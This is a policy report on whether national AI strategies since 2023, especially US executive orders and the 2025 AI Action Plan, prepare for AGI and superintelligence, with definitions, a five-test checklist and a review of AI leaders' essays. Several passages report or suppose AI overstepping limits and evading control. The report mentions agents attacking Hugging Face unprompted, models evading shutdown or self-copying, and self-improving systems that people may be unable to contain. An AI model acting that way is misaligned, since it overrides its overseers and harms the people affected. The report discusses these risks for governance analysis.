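# Treatment of AGI and superintelligence in national AI strategies since 2023

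## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what counts as planning for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning something new. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such tasks. Whether anyone has already built AGI depends on the definition used. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims and actions for AI across the whole state. Judging whether the strategies published since 2023 prepare for AGI or superintelligence requires clear definitions of both terms and a standard for what counts as preparation.

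Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which may still be far from AGI. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it. A runaway program that an engineer shuts down is an accident, but one that has copied itself to machines the engineer cannot reach is closer to loss of control. A fairly narrow system that is good at hacking could do this, so the concern does not strictly depend on AGI, though it grows with capability. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs work on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, counted AGI and superintelligence among the scenarios for which the world is least ready. He also warned against developing superintelligence "before we know how to actually control them" (Republic World, *AI Impact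 Summit 2026*, 2026).

### How far the definitions differ

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eight Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that a hundred AI experts would define AGI in a hundred related ways. It reviews nine existing definitions. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks.

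Morris and colleagues answered with a set of levels modelled on those that engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A general system is "Emerging" if it does as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. It must reach a level on most tasks to get that rating, so a Competent system may still be superhuman at a few. Narrow systems are rated separately, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman. As of September 2023, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI.

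The older definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the ladder. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's is at Emerging, OpenAI's is at Virtuoso, and many of the others are at Competent. This matters when reading government plans, because if a minister promises to be ready "before AGI arrives", the deadline has already passed under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but may be years away under others.

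The ladder has gaps, some of them acknowledged when it was proposed. It has no benchmark, and it doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, beyond a guess that the share would be very high but probably short of 100 per cent. It also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems that act with some independence, credits this last objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses five grades instead.

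*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It tests for ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human mental abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 per cent of the score and is divided into smaller tasks. For example, a top mark in the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, taken by American high-school students, can earn one percentage point if the system has not simply memorised the answers. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored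 57 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models.

The total hides large differences between abilities. GPT-5 earned 9 or 10 points each for knowledge, for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile beside the score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and treats general intelligence as sufficiency in every domain, so that strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. The result therefore depends on how the scores are combined, since GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 but have a product of zero.

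*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system that performs only when prompted would count as AGI. This matters to governments because a system that waits for questions raises different problems from one that pursues a goal unsupervised for weeks. OpenAI's definition covers only the second kind.

Superintelligence has an older and looser definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from getting on with people to making scientific discoveries. He left open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects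 and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He specified no percentile or test. Morris and colleagues make artificial superintelligence their highest level, but their definition is less demanding in one respect, since a system could meet it by outperforming everyone only slightly.

The two terms also overlap. One sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) limits AGI to AI that outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive task. Morris and colleagues would call such a system superintelligent.

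| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | Over what range | How one would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | A benchmark that they describe but do not supply |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Humans, without further detail | Most economically valuable work | Economic performance |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Adapted human tests, scored out of 100 |
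| Superintelligence, Bostrom | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Practically every field | No method given |

Google DeepMind returned to the question in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), arguing that weak measurement makes it hard for policymakers to govern effectively. This is a fair objection to rules that take effect at a measured threshold, but it does not excuse governments from planning, because they can choose one of the definitions above, state their choice, and change it later.

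### What a national AI strategy is

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out what it wants from AI and what its ministries will do about it. A ministry for science, digital affairs or the economy, or the office of the president or prime minister, usually drafts the strategy, and the cabinet or the head of government approves it. Strategies commonly cover five to ten years, though some have no end date. China's State Council set goals to 2030 in its 2017 plan, and the British government described its 2021 strategy as a ten-year plan. To plan that far ahead, drafters must take some view, even a tacit one, of what AI will be able to do towards the end of the period.

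A national AI strategy is weaker than a law. Courts enforce laws and may penalise people who break them, whereas a ministry that ignores its own strategy will mostly face embarrassment. A strategy also doesn't authorise spending, as a budget does. The sums it lists may be existing funds relabelled, or may never reach a budget. Armed forces and intelligence services may also hold classified plans. If a published strategy doesn't mention AGI, that is therefore only weak evidence that the state has no plans for it.

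### Five tests

The checklist below is a working tool with no official standing. It applies to what the drafters put on the page.

1. Name: do they mention AGI or superintelligence, or use an obvious synonym such as "human-level AI"?
2. Definition: do they describe the thing well enough that two readers would agree on whether a given system is an example?
3. Date: do they give a year, a range or a probability for its arrival?
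4. Resources: do they assign the subject to a particular office, or set money aside for it?
5. Response: do they state triggers, meaning events that somebody could observe, and what officials will do when one occurs?

The invented sentence "The Ministry of Digital Affairs will prepare the country to benefit from artificial general intelligence by 2035" passes only one of the five tests, because it names AGI. It doesn't define the term, so the ministry is already late if AGI means the Emerging level but may be early if it means the Virtuoso level. The year 2035 is the ministry's deadline for being prepared, not an estimate of when AGI will arrive. The sentence comes close to passing on resources because it names a ministry, but that ministry presumably has other duties, and no unit, post or money is assigned to this task. It also fails on response, since "prepare the country to benefit" doesn't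 commit anyone to a specific action on a specific date.

The drafters could fix it by defining AGI as a system that performs at or above the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and by reporting their advisers' judgement that it has an even chance of arriving before 2033. They could add that a unit of thirty people will test leading models twice a year, and that if a model reaches the AGI level, the cabinet will decide within a week whether it may run in power, water and payment networks. The revised version would pass all five tests. It might still be a bad plan, because the tests check only whether planning has taken place, not whether it is wise. The forecast could be unreasonable, and a week could be far too long.

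Because forecasters disagree by decades, a strategy can pass the date test with a wide range, or with a statement that AGI could come in any year from now on with some stated probability. It fails only if it gives no view. The tests also depend on one another, since a government needs a definition to tell whether a trigger has occurred and an office to watch for it. A total out of five is therefore misleading on its own, in the same way as the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, because a strategy could score three by passing on name, definition and date while offering only a forecast and no plan.

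### The word and the thing

Counting words is the quickest way to compare strategies, but it is unreliable on its own. A search for "AGI" gives equal weight to a warning, a boast, a footnote and a sentence that puts the subject out of scope. It also misses synonyms that the searcher did not think of. Translation can be ambiguous, since the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as large language models. Officials can also change the vocabulary. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that US executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" for all artificial intelligence, although the phrase keeps the old legal meaning for now. A plan can therefore use the terms without preparing for AGI or superintelligence, and the tests on definition, resources and response are meant to identify such plans.

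A strategy can also prepare for AGI without using the term. Suppose that a strategy never mentions AGI but sets up an office to test whether leading models can do AI research unaided, requires developers to report within a day any model that evades shutdown, and lets a minister suspend that model's use. Counting mentions of AGI would give this strategy a score of zero. Under the checklist, it fails on name and date but passes on resources and response, which is a more accurate result. Such cases are likely, because some of the capabilities that matter most to a state could arrive before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that may come before or after it, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out all AI research and development without people.

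Incident reporting and model testing are useful whether or not AGI ever arrives. Counting every such capability-neutral measure as planning for AGI would be too generous, because nearly all states would then qualify, including those whose officials have never discussed AGI. A stricter rule is to count a measure under resources or response only where its drafters tie it to loss of control, to automated AI research, or to systems that match people across most cognitive work. A general duty to report software failures does not meet that rule. It may still help when an advanced system fails, but only if somebody notices the failure and can still act on it, and neither is certain with a system at the Virtuoso level or above.

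## Superintelligence as a stated aim in the essays of AI company leaders

Since October 2024, leaders of several of the largest AI companies have published signed essays on what they are building and how soon they expect to have it. Some name superintelligence as their company's aim, and others forecast something very similar under another name. All of these leaders also raise money, hire researchers or lobby legislators.

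### Who names it as an aim

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. By July 2026 he was looking beyond superintelligence, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

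In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in the company's short letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta meant to bring a personal version of it to everyone. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. Suleyman (2025) rejects the idea of a race to AGI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, but Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported the announcement as Microsoft joining the race for superintelligence.

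Chinese companies have declared similar aims. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to assist them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He placed current systems in the second stage and tied the vision to Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, says its mission is to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity".

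Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written more on the subject than any of the others and is the least willing to use the usual terms. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* notes that he prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he considers imprecise and too loaded with science fiction. He presents powerful AI mainly as something that is coming and that careful companies and democratic countries should build before careless or authoritarian ones do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, more bluntly describes Anthropic as "racing to superintelligence", but the phrase is his, not Amodei's.

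### What they mean by it

Altman doesn't define superintelligence in either essay, and OpenAI's usage of AGI has shifted. Time explained his phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" by citing the definition in the company's charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most valuable work. A month after *Reflections*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" in "Three Observations" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This is a less demanding definition, since "many fields" may be fewer than most jobs and a system can reach human level without outperforming humans.

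A third definition came from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, the companies agreed to treat AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. Because this definition is based on commercial success, a very good narrow product might meet it. Fortune (2025) reported that the OpenAI deal had also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, until the terms changed and Suleyman could form his team.

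Zuckerberg's letter does not define superintelligence, so a reader could not tell from it whether a given product had reached the goal. He describes an assistant that knows its user deeply, probably runs on devices such as glasses, and helps the user create things, have adventures and be a better friend. None of this requires superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though Zuckerberg may well expect that too, since he also writes of AI that discovers things nobody can now imagine.

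Suleyman defines AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. His humanist version of superintelligence is "incredibly advanced" AI that always works in the service of people, tends to stay within one domain and has limited autonomy. His main example is a medical system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20 per cent at most. Such a system would count as narrow on the DeepMind ladder of Morris and colleagues, however well it performed, as AlphaFold does. The AI that Microsoft says it will build may therefore not be superintelligence by Suleyman's own general definition.

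Amodei defines his term, "powerful AI", more precisely than the other leaders define theirs. In his 2024 definition, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use text, audio, video, a keyboard and the internet as a remote worker would, and it can complete tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working many times faster than a person. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This goes beyond most definitions of AGI and comes close to Bostrom's superintelligence, so a search for the word "superintelligence" would miss one of the boldest forecasts in the industry.

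### Dates and the automation of AI research

None of the American essays gives a year for superintelligence. Altman's dated forecasts in *The Gentle Singularity* are for lesser developments: systems that produce novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Meta's letter calls the rest of this decade "the decisive period" for the path the technology will take. Suleyman prefers to discuss purpose rather than timing, but he expects medical superintelligence "in the next few years". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes.

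Amodei comes closest to giving a date. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, again put it as little as one to two years away, or considerably further, and asked readers to imagine his "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. In fifteen months, his earliest date had become roughly a year later. He hedged both times, so the prediction did not fail, but a ministry that planned around "one to two years" would have had to move its deadline.

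Several of these leaders expect superintelligence to arrive sooner because AI will help to build better AI. Zuckerberg reported "glimpses" of systems improving themselves. Altman called the use of current tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and added that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, progress would obviously be very different. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Writing code is only part of research, however, and a person may still decide which experiments are worth running.

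In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI, an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that the company might fail. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was keeping the second. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study, which is presumably much of what would have to change to meet the 2028 goal.

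### Benefits, dangers and requests to governments

The table compares the seven American essays.

| Text | Term | Definition | Aim or forecast | Promised benefits | Named dangers | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Reflections* | AGI, then superintelligence | None stated | Aim | Faster science, abundance | None specific | Nothing |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Superintelligence | None stated | Both | Scientific discovery, cheap intelligence and energy | Misalignment, job losses, concentrated power | Nothing directly; society should set "broad bounds" |
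| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* | Personal superintelligence | None stated | Aim | Personal empowerment | "Novel safety concerns", replacement of people | Nothing |
| Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Humanist superintelligence | Very advanced AI that always serves people, usually in one domain | Aim | Medicine, AI companions, clean energy | Loss of control | Coordination with companies; a discussion of laws |
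| Amodei (2024), *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields, able to work unsupervised | Forecast | A century of progress in 5–10 years | Use by authoritarian states | A democratic lead in AI and chips |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | As in 2024 | Forecast | As in 2024 | Loss of control, biological weapons, seizure of power, job losses | Transparency laws, chip export controls |
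| Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier* | AI at "critical levels of capability" | Described by examples of the harm it could do | Forecast, with a plan to slow down | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Compulsory outside evaluators; help with coordination |

Altman and Zuckerberg both expect enormous changes but make no specific requests of governments. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes first solving alignment, meaning that developers can reliably get AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He wants the world to start discussing the limits on its use soon, but he doesn't say who should convene the discussion or what happens if alignment fails.

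Suleyman is more direct about that possibility, writing that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. If it can keep improving itself, he adds, people will have to contain it "in perpetuity", and every government and start-up will have to take part. He also told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But he makes only general requests, for "meaningful coordination" between companies and governments and some thought about which laws and norms should apply.

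Amodei's requests are far more specific, and they have grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposes three steps:

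1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed itself to this and called on governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
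3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, lists five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI never fully takes over its own improvement, and would slow progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he still supports keeping advanced chips from China. He doesn't want companies to wait for legislation, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to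 pace AI development*. A state that wrote his speed limit into its strategy, with an office to enforce it, would have a strong claim to pass the tests on resources and response, because the measure is tied directly to automated AI research.

### How far the essays are evidence

Sceptics object that these essays are marketing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches", and complains that *The Gentle Singularity* treats AI as all upside. That complaint is a little unfair, since the essay mentions misalignment and the loss of whole classes of jobs, but it is reasonable to suspect marketing. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease, 2025) is friendlier and takes the essay seriously, but also treats it as an attempt to persuade as well as inform.

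The circumstances of publication support the sceptics. TechSpot noted that Zuckerberg's letter came out just before Meta's quarterly earnings report. Suleyman's essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. In a September 2025 post, Altman suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer, and promised news about how OpenAI would finance its data centres. Amodei published his call to slow down while American regulators had Anthropic's confidential draft filing for a stock market listing, a tension that Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Quartz reads *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a positioning statement. On this view, warnings promote a company as well as promises do, because a product that might endanger civilisation must be powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals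 more than the company that proposes them.

One reply is that the authors are sincere. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. This may be true, but outsiders can do little to check it, and a sincere person can still be wrong about dates. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as a ploy ahead of the listing, while others thought its proposal was nowhere near strong enough.

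Even as sales pitches, the essays are fairly good evidence that the companies are trying to build superintelligence, since company leaders use them to explain to investors and recruits what their money and work are for. They are weaker evidence of whether and when the companies will succeed, because the leaders have an interest in the answer and no special authority beyond some early knowledge of unreleased models. Commercial interest probably pushes them to overstate how near the technology is, and it may also push them to understate how dangerous it is. Mowshowitz, for example, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. A government that discounts the essays as hype should therefore be wary of discounting the warnings by the same amount.

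The companies' conduct is also some evidence that they take AGI seriously. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract worth billions, and Microsoft accepted a limit on its own research under it, which would be unlikely if AGI were only a slogan. OpenAI's targets for automated research are evidence for a similar reason, since missing a published month and year could embarrass the company. However, OpenAI grades its own work, as it did with the research intern, and a vague enough definition of "researcher" would let it declare success on time. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could help. Ministries could also set their own test for an automated researcher now, well before OpenAI's target of March 2028, which falls within any strategy that runs to 2030.

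## The wording of United States strategy documents

American presidents have set AI policy mainly through executive orders and memoranda. These instruct federal agencies without needing a vote in Congress, and they last only until a president withdraws them. American AI policy and its vocabulary have therefore changed quickly since 2023.

### The Biden documents and their revocation

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report safety-test results for the most powerful models, which it defined partly by the dangers they could pose, including evading human control through deception. This duty would count as preparation under the stricter rule set out earlier, because the order linked it to loss of control.

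The order also called for a memorandum on national security, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Biden issued the nearly 40-page document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, a year later, on 24 October 2024. A fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), stated its premise that advances at the frontier of AI would matter greatly for national security and foreign policy "in the near future", a loose forecast that gives no year.

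Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The memorandum remained in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

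### A word search of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI strategy, and its three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser.

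America's AI Action Plan does not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "catastrophic". "Frontier" appears 13 times, excluding the table of contents. Ten of these refer to AI models, projects or developers. The other three are in a quotation from Trump about scientific discovery, a line about promising research, and a passage on new energy sources such as geothermal power.

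"Control" and words built on it appear about 25 times, but only four of these uses concern control over AI systems. Roughly three-quarters concern export controls, the rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. A few others concern controlled access to government data or controlling stakes in companies.

Searching the document for synonyms of AGI adds little. It says America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and calls for research into "new and transformative paradigms". It justifies heavily protected data centres partly by "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". These passages evidently refer to much more capable AI, but they do not compare it with people, so a reader can't tell whether they mean AGI or merely better software.

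### What the plan would have agencies do

Four passages in America's AI Action Plan bear on the dangers that Suleyman and Amodei describe. The first concerns interpretability (research into why a model produces the output it does), control, and robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly when somebody tries to trick it). The plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain a particular output, which makes a system's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, in partnership with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses, and recommends including these subjects in the next federal research plan.

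America's AI Action Plan calls for research on AI interpretability, control and robustness because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is a different worry from a system that nobody can switch off. The same research could help with both, but the plan gives only the first as a reason.

The AI Action Plan's passage on frontier models begins with the risk that the most powerful systems will help people mount cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test American models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It would also examine foreign systems for back doors and other malicious behaviour, and agencies would recruit leading researchers to keep the tests up to date. The passage says that because America leads in AI, the dangers in its models are likely to preview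 what its adversaries will soon have. It does not require developers to submit their models, and it does not specify what CAISI should do if a model proves dangerous. Its list of risks does not include automated AI research or a model's ability to escape supervision.

America's AI Action Plan is firmest on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and the plan warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen requested sequences and verify their customers. It calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on the institutions' word. The White House science office would also help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. These checks would be useful whether AI improved a great deal or not at all, because they apply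 when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical substance. They would work less well against somebody who could avoid the suppliers that screen orders.

The plan's proposals on incidents assume that AI systems may fail and disrupt critical services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks, would add AI to its existing playbooks, so that the security chief of an affected agency knows to consult the agency's chief AI officer and CAISI. A separate centre would share warnings about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. These measures suit incidents such as a chatbot leaking records or a faulty system at a power company. The plan does not require companies to report incidents,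 and it includes no procedure for a system that resists being shut down.

A passage on jobs comes closer to planning for AGI than any of these. The Labor Department would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the labour market and carry out "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". An economist there could reasonably include a scenario in which AI matches people at most work. In their introduction, however, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promise that AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". AGI in OpenAI's sense would probably make that forecast false. The drafters seem not entirely certain of it, as they also propose rapid retraining for workers whom AI displaces.

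### The plan under the five tests

The plan does not name AGI, define it or give a date for it. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that it lists steps for the coming one to three years. That timeframe is for agency action and does not indicate whether or when the drafters expected AGI.

The plan narrowly fails the resources test, which was the closest of the judgements. The Pentagon programme has a lead agency, and its subject, "AI control systems", would be central to any preparation for loss of control. It falls short of the stricter rule because the plan links it only to reliability in national security. Ball describes the plan's steps as using existing funding and legal authority, so it also sets aside no new money. One added sentence about systems acting outside human direction would probably have changed the result.

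The plan also fails to set out a response to AGI. Its incident playbooks would list whom officials should consult after a failure, but it specifies no event that would show AGI to be near and no decision that would follow. Its one real contingency would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. That measure is meant for a war in which the armed forces need more AI, not for an emergency that AI has caused.

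The plan can be criticised on its own terms because it describes a race for "global dominance", and compares it with the space race, without saying where the race ends. Altman and Zuckerberg do give an end point, saying their companies are heading for superintelligence. If they get there, the United States will have a technology that its government has published no instructions for handling. The AI policy database AGORA notes in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan applies primarily to the government rather than to private companies, which are building the technology.

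*America's AI Action Plan* is openly a competitiveness plan, introduced on the government's AI website as "America's roadmap to win the race", so its defenders can reply that it need not cover subjects outside that purpose. Officials who must agree on a text across many agencies also have good reason to leave out "AGI", a term whose meaning experts dispute. Ball adds that the drafters asked what foundations they could lay with existing tools so that the country would succeed with advanced AI later. A testing centre staffed by good researchers, for example, would be useful for AGI even if its founding document never used the term.

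This explains the omission well, but it covers only part of the plan's aims. America's AI Action Plan also includes among its principles preventing misuse and theft and "monitor[ing] for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which it says will require constant vigilance. The short horizon does little to excuse the omission either. Three years from July 2025 is July 2028, which is after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher and after the year in which Amodei asked readers to imagine his country of geniuses appearing. Both dates could reasonably be considered too early, but the plan does not make that argument. If it was never meant to deal with such systems, another document would have to.

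### Later orders on science, state laws and hacking

The most ambitious of the later documents is the executive order of 24 November 2025 that launched Trump's Genesis Mission. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. It assigns the mission to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop" platform, in which the results of each experiment are used to choose the next.

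The Genesis Mission is a plan to speed up science with AI. It is close to automated AI research, since a platform that can choose experiments in chemistry might one day choose them in machine learning. But its announced aim is scientific discovery in general, so it does not count as preparation for AGI or superintelligence. The order also shows why searching for the word "frontier" can mislead. Its opening, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* reproduces, describes AI as an important frontier of scientific discovery and is not referring to the most capable models.

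Order 14365, aimed at the American states, followed in December 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump begins with national "dominance across many domains" and accuses his predecessor of trying to paralyse the industry. According to the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national priorities and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for federal legislation.

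The administration created an office and attached money to the goal of stopping states from regulating inconsistently. Whether this makes the country less prepared for AGI depends on what the challenged laws contain and what Congress replaces them with. If the task force defeated a badly drafted rule on hiring software in court, it would make no difference, but defeating a state law on dangerous models would leave the country less prepared if Congress passed nothing in its place.

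Trump returned to advanced AI in June 2026, signing two documents in the same week. One of them, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, replaced Biden's memorandum and directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* calls it the national security complement to his broader agenda. As Edwards summarises it, agencies must also ensure that their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable". "Controllable" is closer to the language of loss of control than most of the Action Plan, but here it is mainly a purchasing requirement. It applies to the systems that national security agencies use, and would not obviously cover an unreleased model running on a company's own machines.

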